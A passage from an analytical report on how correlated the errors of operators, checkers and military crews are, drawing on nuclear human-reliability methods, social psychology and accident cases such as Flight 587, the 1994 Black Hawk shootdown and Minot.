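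THERP uses five levels for the degree of dependence, d, between related tasks. The analyst picks a level, and if the earlier task has failed, the chance of failing the next one rises from p to p + d(1 − p). The table shows the results for an operator and a checker who each err once in a hundred times.

| Level | Chance that the checker errs, given that the operator has | d | That chance at p = 0.01 | Chance that both err | Roughly once in |
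|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 5% | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 14.3% | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 660 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 50% | 0.505 | 0.005 | 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

If the checker errs once in a hundred times, an independent check cuts the crew's error rate a hundredfold. The check cuts it only seventeenfold at low dependence, the mildest level above zero, and by half at high dependence. At the upper levels, making an already reliable checker more reliable hardly helps. At high dependence, improving the checker from one error in a hundred to one in a thousand lowers the chance of missing the operator's error only from 0.505 to 0.5005.

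Analysts choose the level of dependence by judgement. A 1980 draft of the handbook, published by the NRC, advises them to assume more dependence when two tasks are close in time or space, when they serve the same function, or when the people involved have similar status, training and responsibilities. It also advises them to choose the higher level when in doubt. The draft calls complete independence between an operator and a checker "most unusual".

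The draft uses a tax return to show how much the method of checking matters. If someone adds a column of figures from the top and checks the total by adding from the top again, the check is highly dependent on the first addition. Adding from the bottom makes the dependence low, but not zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 in both directions. If the person waits a day and starts afresh, the two sets of arithmetic are practically independent. But an ambiguous instruction on the form will probably mislead the same reader again the next day. So a check can be independent for slips but highly dependent for misunderstandings. For a weapon crew, rereading the same ambiguous radar track is therefore a weaker check than consulting a different sensor.

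Later methods turned this advice into rules. SPAR-H, a simplified method that NRC uses, has a table with four questions: whether the same crew performs both tasks, whether the tasks are close in time, whether they are in the same location, and whether no new cues appear between them. If all four answers are yes, the table gives complete dependence. SPAR-H also has a rule for series of checkers, which Whaley and Kelly (2012) explain in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*. The third error in a series must have at least moderate dependence, and the fourth at least high dependence. If the second has low dependence and everyone's p is 0.01, an operator and three checkers all fail about once in 22,000 times, compared with once in a hundred million if their errors were independent. Whaley and Kelly restrict the rule to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder and whose relationship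 with the operator could affect the check, for instance because they know and trust each other.

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) describes NRC's newest method, which starts from causes instead of fixed levels. The analyst asks how the first failure affects the second task. It might leave the crew misunderstanding the plant's condition, with less time, or short of staff or tools. Each effect has a value, d, and the formula for a single effect is again p + d(1 − p). If the same people carry a biased or wrong understanding from one task to the next, d is 5, 10 or 30 per cent, depending on how badly it misleads them. The analyst can drop this effect if, for example, someone outside the group is there to question their interpretation.

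### Limits on very small probabilities

Multiplying several small error probabilities can give an implausibly low figure. Three independent people who each err once in a hundred times would all fail once in a million. NRC guidance therefore suggests that the joint human error probability, the chance that all the human failures in one accident sequence occur, should not go below about one in 100,000 without a justification. In *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) trace the limit's history and report that later documents sometimes relax it to one in a million. The original reasoning was that analysts can hardly rule out events, such as a heart attack in the control room, that could make several actions fail at once.

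Presley and colleagues accept much of the case for a limit. They agree that methods of assessing dependence vary widely in quality, and that some causes of shared failure, such as a weak safety culture, don't appear in the calculations at all. A very low estimate can also remove a dangerous sequence from the analysis before anyone reviews it. But they object to applying the limit automatically, because it can give the same probability to a sequence with two chances of recovery and one with five. It can also count a single cause twice. If the same heart attack would make two combinations of actions fail, giving each the minimum of one in 100,000 doubles the apparent risk. The limit also doesn't help a plant find out what makes its checks fail together.

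The limit matters mostly to analysts who assume near-independence. With p = 0.01 and moderate dependence between successive people, all three people fail about 2.3 times in 10,000, far above the minimum. A military that claims a one-in-a-million risk by multiplying the error rates of an operator, a supervisor and a commander is assuming their errors are independent, which is the assumption the limit was meant to catch.

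### Testing the numbers

Swain and Guttmann had little data to support their dependence values of 5, 14.3 and 50 per cent. According to the 1980 draft, they chose values that would give "believable answers" for the usual range of error rates in nuclear plants. They tried a logarithmic scale and rejected it because its joint probabilities seemed too low. They had also used values of roughly 25, 50 and 75 per cent, but dropped them because the step from zero to low dependence was too large. They called the new values interim and said analysts with real data should use that data instead.

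More than forty years later, Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, tried to measure d. Their data come from student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 per cent power by following a written procedure. For each pair of steps, they counted the trials in which a participant failed the earlier step (w) and the trials in which the participant failed both (m). Rearranging THERP's formula then gives

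d = (m/w − k) / (1 − k)

where k is the chance of failing the later step if the earlier one had no influence on it. The eight pairs of steps in their results have degrees of dependence from 20 to 100 per cent, with an average of 54. All eight are above THERP's moderate level, and two reach complete dependence.

These figures are very uncertain because each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures. For one pair, the estimate of 53 per cent comes from two joint failures among about four failures of the earlier step. An exact 95 per cent confidence interval for two out of four runs from about 7 to 93 per cent. Every pair in the list also had at least one joint failure. A pair with none would score zero, so the average of these eight cannot be applied to pairs of steps in general.

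The value of k causes another problem. Yang and Park took 0.001 from SPAR-H, although participants failed the earlier steps in 6 to 33 per cent of trials. They reason that earlier mistakes had already raised the observed failure rates, so those rates can't serve as a baseline free of dependence. That is fair, but setting k at 0.001 treats nearly all of a step's difficulty as dependence. Participants failed the later step in the 53 per cent pair a third of the time. With that rate as k, d falls to about 30 per cent. The true baseline probably lies between the two, so even without sampling error this pair would only place d between 30 and 53 per cent.

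Yang and Park also looked for factors that predict d. In their preliminary regression, dependence was 26 percentage points lower when two steps used different areas of the screen, and 40 points lower when the steps were different types of task. Both results fit the handbook's advice. But dependence was 28 points higher when the steps called for different kinds of thinking. Yang and Park suggest these steps may be two halves of one job, such as a diagnosis and the action that follows from it.

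The experiment examined successive actions by one person, but a weapon crew's safety depends on whether a second person catches the first one's error. One person's actions come from the same memory and train of thought, so they may well be more dependent on each other than the actions of two people. The researchers used students because professional operators rarely erred on such a simple simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how dependent the rare errors of skilled crews are.

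### Whether dependence is real

Some specialists think analysts assume too much dependence. In *Assessing Dependency in SPAR-H*, Blackman and Boring argue that analysts should not expect to apply dependence often, and that overusing it makes error estimates inaccurate. A later paper, *Is Dependency in Human Reliability Analysis a Real Phenomenon?* (Mortenson and Boring, 2021), raises a stronger doubt in its title and calls for research to refine the concept. Kim (2022) cites Mortenson and Boring for the view that theoretical and empirical evidence of dependence is scarce.

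THERP dealt with small steps within one job, such as pressing two neighbouring switches. Boring (2015), in *A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events*, points out that analysts now apply its formulas between whole jobs, each made up of many steps. He says this departs from the formulas' original purpose, though he doesn't call the results invalid. Whaley, Boring and colleagues (2007), in *Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA*, found that analysts commonly calculate a level of dependence without first asking whether there is any.

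Whaley and Kelly consider dependence between errors in different jobs the exception. They say it arises when people carry a wrong understanding of the situation from one job to the next, and that a slip by an operator who understands the situation correctly doesn't make the next error more likely. Strong enough new information also corrects a wrong understanding. Their example is a shut-down reactor that lost about 2,000 gallons of coolant through an open valve. If the operators had failed to notice the loss, they would still have had 70 minutes to inject water. By then the pumps would have been drawing in gas and setting off alarms, so Whaley and Kelly treat a failure to inject water as independent of the failure to notice the loss.

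All seven of the late Halden crews with stuck gauges acted before the second deadline, which supports Whaley and Kelly. But crews can recover this way only if they have time and new evidence that they believe. Whaley and Kelly also warn that a change of crew or a long interval doesn't guarantee independence, because people in one organisation may share the same wrong belief.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, separate the effect of a shared condition, such as a confusing procedure, from the direct influence of a first failure that adds stress or uses up time. The critics mostly doubt this direct influence ("error begets error"). Boring's own model leaves it out but still produces dependence through shared conditions such as stress.

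The chance that an error gets past a crew's check is the same whichever cause is at work. In the example at the start of this section, the operator and checker didn't influence each other, yet the checker's dependence on the operator was 0.42, close to THERP's high level. An analyst who assumed independence there would have underestimated the crew's failures by a factor of about 23. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. Keeping the checker from hearing the operator's answer removes direct influence, but a false reading that both see will still mislead them.

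### Rank, trust and agreement

Social psychologists and aviation researchers have studied direct influence between people more thoroughly than reliability analysts have, and much of their work concerns rank. Torrance (1954), in *Some Consequences of Power Differences on Decision Making in Permanent and Temporary Three-Man Groups*, gave puzzles to bomber crews of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. If the pilot had the right answer, the crew nearly always adopted it. Gunners with the right answer failed to persuade their crews much more often than pilots did, so some crews got a puzzle wrong even though their most junior member had solved it. Something similar happened in one crew at Halden, where the operators doubted the stuck gauges but the supervisor disagreed.

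*Study of Simulated Airline Pilot Incapacitation* (Harper, Kidera and Cullen, 1971) tested whether first officers would take over when captains in a flight simulator pretended to become subtly incapacitated during the final approach. In about a quarter of the flights, the first officer did not take over in time and the simulated aircraft crashed. If a first officer flying alone would almost never crash on such an approach, d is about 25 per cent, between THERP's moderate and high levels. Airlines have since trained first officers to challenge captains, so the figure may be lower now.

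Hospital experiments suggest that nurses' deference to doctors depends heavily on circumstances. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Hofling and colleagues had an unknown doctor telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one set out to give it before an observer stopped them. In *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977), Rank and Jacobson ran a similar experiment with a familiar drug and let the nurses consult colleagues. Only two of 18 went along with the order. Nurses seem much more likely to catch a doctor's error when they know the drug and can talk to someone else.

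People of equal rank also influence one another. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines, a task on which they almost never erred alone. They answered after other participants who, on his instructions, gave the same wrong answer aloud. One such participant made almost no difference, but two led people to answer wrongly 13.6 per cent of the time, and three 31.8 per cent. Because errors were so rare without this pressure, these percentages are roughly degrees of dependence. They rise with the number of people who have already erred, much as in SPAR-H's rule for third and fourth checkers, although the rule's figure of 50 per cent for the fourth is higher. Asch also found that people with one truthful companion erred about a quarter as often. A single dissenter in a crew can therefore be valuable even without authority over the others.

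A checker may also relax because someone else has already done the work. In *Lean Back or Lean In?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked people to find defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half checked boards that a robot had already inspected. The robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of them on average, and those working after the robot found 3.3, even though both groups searched almost all of each board. The chance of missing a defect rose from about 15 to 34 per cent, which gives a d of about 22 per cent. Both groups faced the same five defects, so the difficulty of the defects can't explain the gap.

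Two people can also rely on the same machine. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared individuals with two-person crews on a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. The crews were about as likely as individuals to follow the aid's wrong advice and to miss events it failed to report, because both members tended to trust it.

### How groupthink has fared in tests

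Kichline and colleagues list groupthink among the reasons one crew's failures may be dependent on one another. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a study of American foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that members of a close-knit group may want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. They censor their own doubts, put pressure on dissenters and take silence for consent. Janis thought the danger was greatest when the group was isolated, under stress and led by someone who stated a preferred answer early.

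Experiments have given little support to the theory's claim that close bonds cause the problem. If they did, long-serving crews would be the worst at checking one another. In *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis*, Flowers (1977) gave 40 four-person teams a crisis to resolve. Some teams were made up of friends and others of strangers, and she trained the leaders either to invite opinions or to push their own. Teams whose leaders invited opinions proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members were friends made no clear difference.

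Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, reviewed the research and found that most of the support for Janis's theory of groupthink came from case studies of known disasters. A researcher who already knows a decision failed can easily find signs of suppressed doubt, and may never look for the same signs behind decisions that succeeded. Baron (2005), in *So Right It's Wrong*, thought that conformity and self-censorship were common. He took the weak results to mean that they arise in ordinary groups, without the special conditions Janis described.

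If Baron is right, mixing up crews so that members don't know each other well would not make their checks independent. The leader's behaviour is a better-supported cause of groupthink than familiarity. Flowers's result and the work on rank both support having the commander ask for the others' readings before giving an opinion. The evidence does not support any particular number for groupthink, so the 5, 10 and 30 per cent in NRC's guidance are better read as planning values for a shared wrong belief than as measurements.

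### When an extra check makes things worse

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that adding guards can make a site less secure, whereas THERP assumes that an added checker at worst has no effect. The paper responds to proposals for more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, and it describes three ways they could reduce security. An added guard may create a new danger that defeats the other guards, most importantly by helping thieves from the inside. Each guard may do less because they expect the others to cover for them. Managers who believe the site is safer may take greater risks elsewhere.

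Each added guard increases the risk that an insider will help an attacker. If each guard has one chance in a thousand of helping, and one helper is enough, the risk is 0.1 per cent with one guard and about 1 per cent with ten. Similarly, a weapon crew is more likely to fire wrongly if more of its members can fire without anyone else's consent. Requiring more people to consent reduces that risk but makes the crew more likely to miss a real attack.

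The higher d is, the smaller the drop in care needed to cancel the benefit of a check. Suppose again that an operator alone errs once in a hundred times, and that adding a checker makes both people equally less careful. If their errors are independent, each person's error rate has to rise tenfold, to 10 per cent, before the pair does as badly as the operator did alone. At moderate dependence a fivefold rise is enough, and at high dependence a twofold rise. The circuit-board experiment found a rise of about twofold in checkers' misses, although that rise came from knowing about the robot's inspection. Sagan's argument is therefore most serious for crews whose checks are already highly dependent. He supports it mainly with cases and reasoning about incentives, which show that extra guards can backfire but not how often they do.

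### Independent and shared double checks

Breast-cancer screening allows a fairly direct comparison of independent and shared checks, because two radiologists commonly read each X-ray. *Blinded Double Reading Yields a Higher Programme Sensitivity than Non-Blinded Double Reading at Digital Screening Mammography* (Klompenhouwer and colleagues, 2015) compared the two methods in a Dutch programme. The programme missed about 17 per cent of cancers when the second reader did not know the first reader's verdict, and about 24 per cent when the second reader did. The independent readers also called back slightly more women for further tests (3.3 per cent compared with 2.8), so their extra detections came with more false alarms.

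Hospitals also use double checks for medicines, with mixed results. Kruse and colleagues (1992), in *Administering Non-Restricted Medications in Hospital*, compared wards where one nurse gave medicines with wards where two did. Recorded errors were 2.98 per thousand doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. If the second nurse's only effect was to catch the first one's errors, about 71 per cent of errors got past the check, which implies a d of about 0.7. The estimate is rough because there were few errors and staff don't record them all.

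A simulation produced a better result for pairs. Douglass and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, planted errors for nurses to find. A wrong drug vial got past 46 per cent of nurses checking alone and none of the pairs. If the nurses' errors were independent, about 21 per cent of pairs would have missed it. A wrong dose for the patient's weight was harder to spot, and got past 91 per cent of single nurses and 67 per cent of pairs, compared with a predicted 83 per cent. The pairs did better than independence would predict on both errors, but the study had only 43 pairs of nurses, divided between the two methods, so the advantage may be partly luck. People may also take more care when they are formally checking a colleague. THERP leaves out this kind of negative relation between errors, which it describes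 as rare.

Rules that require an independent check don't ensure that one takes place. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, watched nurses on children's wards give about 5,000 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of them. Only 36 of those checks, about 1 per cent, were independent. In more than nine out of ten, the first nurse told the second what to expect or the two worked through the check together. These shared checks were not associated with fewer errors than single checks. Where policy did not require a double check, doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors, but the nurses who made that choice may have been more careful in other ways. A military that relies on two-person checks would therefore need to watch how its crews do them, especially whether the second person sees the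 evidence before hearing the first person's answer.

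## Finding what crews share: training, doctrine, fatigue and command culture

Crews that never meet can still have the same instructors, follow the same orders, work the same long hours or answer to commanders with the same priorities. Any of these can be a common cause, a single condition that makes several units fail. The Halden researchers deliberately created a common cause by giving crews a false reading, but accident investigators have to work out afterwards what the people who erred had in common.

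### Rudder training at American Airlines

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, flew into the wake of another airliner shortly after leaving New York. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals back and forth, and within about seven seconds the tail fin broke off. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) that the fin was sound and failed at about twice the highest load expected in service (the "limit load").

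Airline pilots rarely use the rudder except in crosswind landings and after an engine failure. The rudder swings the nose sideways, which rolls the aircraft only after a delay, so a pilot who tries to level the wings with it can easily push too far one way and then the other.

American Airlines had taught its pilots to use the rudder to help control a roll. In 1996 it started a course on recovering from upsets, which it gave to existing pilots and later recruits. It employed about 12,700 pilots by early 2002. In one simulator exercise, the instructor said that the aircraft was taking off behind a Boeing 747. The simulator then rolled the aircraft past 90 degrees. Without the pilots' knowledge, the controls had no effect until the roll had passed 50 degrees or ten seconds had gone by. The NTSB concluded that the exercise could leave pilots believing that wake turbulence is violent and needs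 large, fast control inputs. Pilots of large airliners had usually reported wakes causing rolls of 30 degrees or less.

Investigators later gave six pilots the classroom course and put them through this exercise. On the first attempt, all six turned the control wheel fully and also used the rudder. Before the course existed, a NASA study of 33 upsets in American airliners in 1995 had found that pilots used the rudder in 11. If a third of pilots use the rudder without this training, the probability that all six would do so by chance is 1 in 729. The comparison is loose, because the simulated roll was unusually severe and the instructor had recommended some rudder beforehand. But it suggests that the course led nearly all pilots to use the rudder, when only a minority had done so before.

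The fatal error was much rarer than the training. A captain who had flown with the first officer in 1997 recalled him making rapid, full, alternating rudder inputs in a wake, and had never seen another pilot do this. When challenged, the first officer insisted that the course had taught him to use the rudder that way. The accident therefore involved both a lesson that thousands of pilots had received and a personal tendency to overreact. This supports part of Scharre's claim, since pilots with the same training did not all make the same dangerous error.

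Experts disagreed about the course from the start. In May 1997 one of the airline's flight managers called it "exceptionally dangerous" to teach the rudder as the main way to control a roll. Boeing, Airbus and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent a joint letter of concern that August. The chief pilot replied that the course did not teach "rudder first". The airline added cautions to a training video but kept the course. It still taught everyone one method, so the disagreement did not make the crews more varied.

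Some of the error had nothing to do with American's teaching. FAA's *Findings* (2022), a reprint of the investigators' conclusions, describes a "widespread misunderstanding among pilots" about how much protection an aircraft's structure gives against abrupt control inputs. Airbus's records also show that overloads of the fin were concentrated in two models:

| Airbus model | Flight hours to February 2004 (millions) | Fin overloads involving the rudder pedals |
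|---|---|---|
| A300B2/B4 | 9.8 | 0 |
| A300-600 | 6.7 | 3 |
| A310 | 9.6 | 3 |
| A320 | 32.7 | 0 |
| A330 | 4.2 | 0 |
| A340 | 6.1 | 0 |

If pilots of the older A300B2/B4 had overloaded the fin at the combined rate of the A300-600 and A310, they would have done so 3.6 times on average, and the chance of no such event would have been about 3 per cent. Airbus designed the A300-600 with lighter pedals, which at high speed needed less force than those of any other airliner the NTSB compared. One of the A310 crews flew for the German airline Interflug in 1991, five years before American's course began. Crews from different airlines and countries made similar errors with similar controls, so a force whose crews all use one model of weapon may share errors that come from its design.

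Three crews are known to have loaded the fin beyond one and a half times its limit load: an Interflug crew in 1991, an American Airlines crew in May 1997, and the crew of Flight 587. American changed the exercise after the accident and retrained its A300 pilots in early 2003. Crews at other airlines still reversed the rudder in Newfoundland in 2005 and over Washington State in 2008. The FAA's *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022) concluded that training alone would not prevent such reversals. Since January 2023, makers of most new airliner designs have had to show that the structure can survive a full push on the pedals followed by three full reversals.

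### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The Western coalition had closed the area to Iraqi aircraft. No other aircraft was supposed to enter the area each day until fighters had searched it, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, but the helicopters were already there. The day's flight orders gave no times for them, only the words "as required", and their radios were on a different frequency from the fighters'.

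The fighter pilots tried to identify the helicopters electronically and failed. Each then made a single pass, too fast and too far away to see the markings. The lead pilot decided that they were Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq flew, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two". He later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as agreement. The wingman was a lieutenant colonel and the lead pilot a captain, so rank cannot explain why the wingman didn't object.

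An AWACS radar aircraft was controlling the flights. Its crew knew that the Black Hawks had entered the area, but nobody on board told the fighter pilots, even though they twice reported unknown contacts. The Air Force later charged five officers from the AWACS. Only one faced a court martial, which acquitted him. One of the five, who had the authority to stop the attack, testified that he was still considering whether Iraq had set a trap and had not expected the pilots to act so quickly.

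In *Friendly Fire* (2000), the organisational researcher Scott Snook attributes these failures to "practical drift", in which each unit gradually replaces the written rules with habits that suit its own work, while assuming that other units still follow the rules. The Army's helicopters routinely flew in before the fighters' search, but the fighter pilots expected no friendly aircraft there. AWACS controllers had come to treat the helicopters as largely someone else's responsibility. On this account, the same mismatch between what units did and what other units expected led two pilots and several controllers to make different errors.

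An Air Force official told GAO that over 130 separate mistakes contributed to the shootdown. That count is weak evidence of how often people erred together, because many of the items are likely to be standing conditions, such as the missing flight times, that were present on ordinary days too. If they had all been occasional mistakes, the list would be strong evidence of a common cause, since even ten independent mistakes, each with a chance of one in ten, would coincide only once in ten billion times.

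The operation had flown for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident, so the gap could last for years without causing harm. Many other fighter crews had worked under the same orders without shooting at a friendly aircraft. No one knows how many of them met an unexpected helicopter, so nobody can say whether most would have made the same mistake. The one warning came about a week earlier, when another pair of F-15s initially ignored orders to break off from an Iraqi aircraft outside the closed area. Officials told GAO that discipline among F-15 pilots was poor at the time, and one thought that rivalry with F-16 pilots might have encouraged haste.

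Commanders began fixing the problems within a day of the shootdown. They tightened the rules for attacking helicopters, added the Black Hawks' flight times to the daily orders, and had crews fit radios that could reach the fighters and paint white stripes on the rotor blades. An Air Force task force concluded that the shootdown was not a sign of a wider problem, but the service still recertified every AWACS crew by October 1994.

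### Tired crews in the Pacific

Four US Navy crews had serious accidents in the western Pacific in less than seven months of 2017. The cruiser Antietam ran aground in January, and the cruiser Lake Champlain collided with a fishing boat in May. The destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan on 17 June, and seven sailors died. Nine weeks later the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten died. The Navy's review that autumn covered all four accidents.

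They had overwork and poor training in common. The Government Accountability Office, which reviewed the Black Hawk case under its earlier name, told Congress in September 2017 that ships based in Japan had no dedicated training periods. By that June, 37 per cent of the warfare certifications held by their cruiser and destroyer crews had expired. The office also cited a 2014 Navy study that found sailors on duty for 108 hours a week, against a standard of 80. A 108-hour week leaves about eight and a half hours a day for sleep, meals and everything else. The people on the McCain's bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the 24 hours before the collision.

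The two crews made quite different mistakes, however. The Fitzgerald's officers failed to give way to a ship crossing from their right and didn't call the captain. On the McCain, sailors unknowingly moved steering control to another console and thought the steering had failed. They then slowed only one of the two propellers, which turned the ship towards the tanker. Fatigue and weak training probably made both crews more likely to err, without leading them to the same error.

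A shared rise in the error rate adds little correlation between crews' errors. Suppose rested crews err in 1 per cent of situations and tired crews in 4 per cent, and the whole fleet is tired a quarter of the time. The overall error rate is then 1.75 per cent, and the correlation between two crews' errors, ρ, is only about 0.01. Two crews fail together about one and a half times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If crews are tired at different times, fatigue adds no correlation. Fatigue makes a force less safe mainly by making every crew err more often.

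The Navy responded by adopting fixed watch schedules that follow the body's daily rhythm and by controlling expired certifications more strictly. Even so, in 2021 the Government Accountability Office estimated that only 14 per cent of officers on surface ships were getting enough sleep, and that 67 per cent slept five hours or less a day.

### What sleep experiments show about shared errors

If tired people failed on the same items, fatigue could raise ρ by much more than this. Most sleep experiments cannot show whether they do, because they measure how quickly people respond to a signal that is the same every time. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Van Dongen and colleagues restricted some volunteers to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. These volunteers came to perform as badly as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep, although they felt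 only slightly sleepy. The result shows that tired people lapse more often, but not whether they lapse on the same items.

The timing of attention lapses suggests that tired operators mostly do not fail together. Doran, Van Dongen and Dinges (2001) found in *Sustained Attention Performance during Sleep Deprivation* that sleepy people switch unpredictably between normal responses and lapses. If the lapses are brief and irregular, two tired operators watching the same screen will seldom miss the same signal. People also differ in how badly sleep loss affects them, and Van Dongen's group later found that the same people are affected most each time. These differences give crews unequal error rates but do not make them fail in the same situations.

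Fatigue may make people's errors more alike when the right answer changes. Whitney and colleagues (2015), in *Feedback Blunting*, had volunteers learn which numbers to respond to, then reversed the rule without telling them. Rested people used the feedback to adjust. The 13 who had gone 62 hours without sleep mostly failed to relearn the rule, so their errors fell on the same items, the ones whose meaning had changed. The groups were small and the sleep loss extreme, but many tired weapon crews might similarly keep applying the old rule after a change in the rules of engagement or an enemy's tactics.

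None of these experiments reports error consistency, the measure from vision research that would settle whether sleep loss makes people's errors coincide. On present evidence, sleep loss mostly makes people err more often, and it makes them err on the same items only in particular circumstances. A laboratory could test this cheaply by showing tired and rested people the same ambiguous radar tracks and comparing which ones they got wrong.

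### Minot and Malmstrom

Commanders can make several groups neglect the same duty by treating it as unimportant. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles, six of which still carried nuclear warheads, onto a B-52 bomber due to take them to Louisiana for retirement. The people who took the missiles out of storage, the crew that moved them and the bomber's own crew should each have checked for warheads. The bomber's navigator looked only at the missiles under one wing, which were harmless. Nobody noticed the warheads until about 36 hours later, when a ground crew in Louisiana checked the missiles properly.

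At least three groups had therefore made the same omission within about a day. They hardly discussed the matter with one another, so the omission can be explained without groupthink. People can easily skip a check that almost never turns up a problem, particularly when several others are supposed to make it too. A panel led by retired general Larry Welch reported in 2008 that attention to the nuclear mission had declined for years at many levels of the armed forces.

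A second discovery that year suggested that the neglect extended beyond one base. The Air Force had mistakenly sent nose-cone parts for nuclear missiles to Taiwan in 2006, and nobody had noticed for more than a year. Admiral Kirkland Donald investigated and traced both failures to slipping standards and weak oversight. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, then removed the Air Force's top civilian and its top general. The ground crew in Louisiana had ended the original incident by making a check that earlier groups skipped, but addressing its cause required changes at the top of the service.

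In January 2014, investigators looking into drug use found that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly tests. The number of officers implicated rose from 34 to 92, nearly half of the roughly 190 at the base. Some had sent or received answers, and others had known and kept quiet. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so officers felt they needed 100. When launch officers across the force took a new test soon afterwards, more than nine in ten passed.

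Almost half the officers at the base cheated or tolerated cheating in response to the same incentive, which counts against the claim that people in the same position behave in varied ways. The cheating was a deliberate choice, though, and it didn't cause any error with a missile. Sharing answers could also have spread mistakes. If the officer who circulated them had misunderstood a procedure, everyone who copied them would have given the same wrong answer, and their high scores would have hidden the problem. The Air Force removed nine commanders at the base and changed the tests to pass or fail.

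### Friendly fire in the Red Sea and over Kuwait

Two recent combat cases show why it matters whether several errors come from one crew or from several. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second one. Navy investigators blamed a rapid series of missteps amid rushed training and failed equipment, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). SeaWaves reports that they also found a lack of integrated training opportunities. The strike group had three other damaging accidents on the same deployment, which ended in May 2025, according to Janes.

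Only the Gettysburg's crew was wrong, but it endangered two aircraft within minutes. A crew that misunderstands the situation will probably keep misunderstanding it until corrected, so its successive shots are not independent tests of its judgement. In this respect, Scharre's concept of damage potential, the harm a weapon can do before someone corrects it, applies to crews as well as machines.

In March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es, according to the Associated Press report *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) also describes the incident as Kuwaiti friendly fire. If one crew fired on all three aircraft, the case resembles the Gettysburg's. If several crews decided separately, they failed together in the way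 that Scharre thought extremely unlikely among people, though on a much smaller scale. Until we know which happened, we should not count the three aircraft as three crews' errors.

Friendly fire has continued since. The US military has preliminarily found that "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft brought down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The full investigation is not finished, so it is too early to say what this case has in common with the others.

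### People who judged differently

In the best-known case on the other side, Stanislav Petrov rejected the Soviet missile warning in 1983. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing, but he later said he was far from certain. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

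A single success is consistent with almost any level of variation among officers. If one officer faces a situation and gets it right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of officers who would have done the same runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent. Petrov thought he was unusual. He told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. If he was right that they would have passed on the warning as real, most officers in his post would have made the same mistake.

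Other crews have rejected false warnings. In November 1979 someone mistakenly put a training scenario on the live screens of the American warning system, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings of attack. Officers checked the warnings against other sensors and dismissed them. These cases suggest that people can catch such errors fairly reliably when they have a second source of evidence and a few minutes to use it. But the record could hardly include the worst failures, because a nuclear war might have left nobody to compile it.

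How much one dissenter can do depends on their position in the chain of command or warning. The warning had to pass through Petrov, so his doubt could stop it. The AWACS officer who called off the F-15s a week before the Black Hawk shootdown was in a similar position, and he repeated his order until the pilots obeyed. In a force of a hundred separate batteries, one commander with Petrov's judgement would hold fire, but the other ninety-nine could still shoot.

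In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. David Carlson, the captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, had been following the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. The two crews reached different conclusions in much the same situation, as Scharre would expect. Carlson's judgement kept his own ship from firing but did not help the airliner. Variety among crews can prevent an attack on a friendly target only if it is spread across most of the force or if it includes a person who can stop everyone else.

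### Why accident records cannot give the correlation

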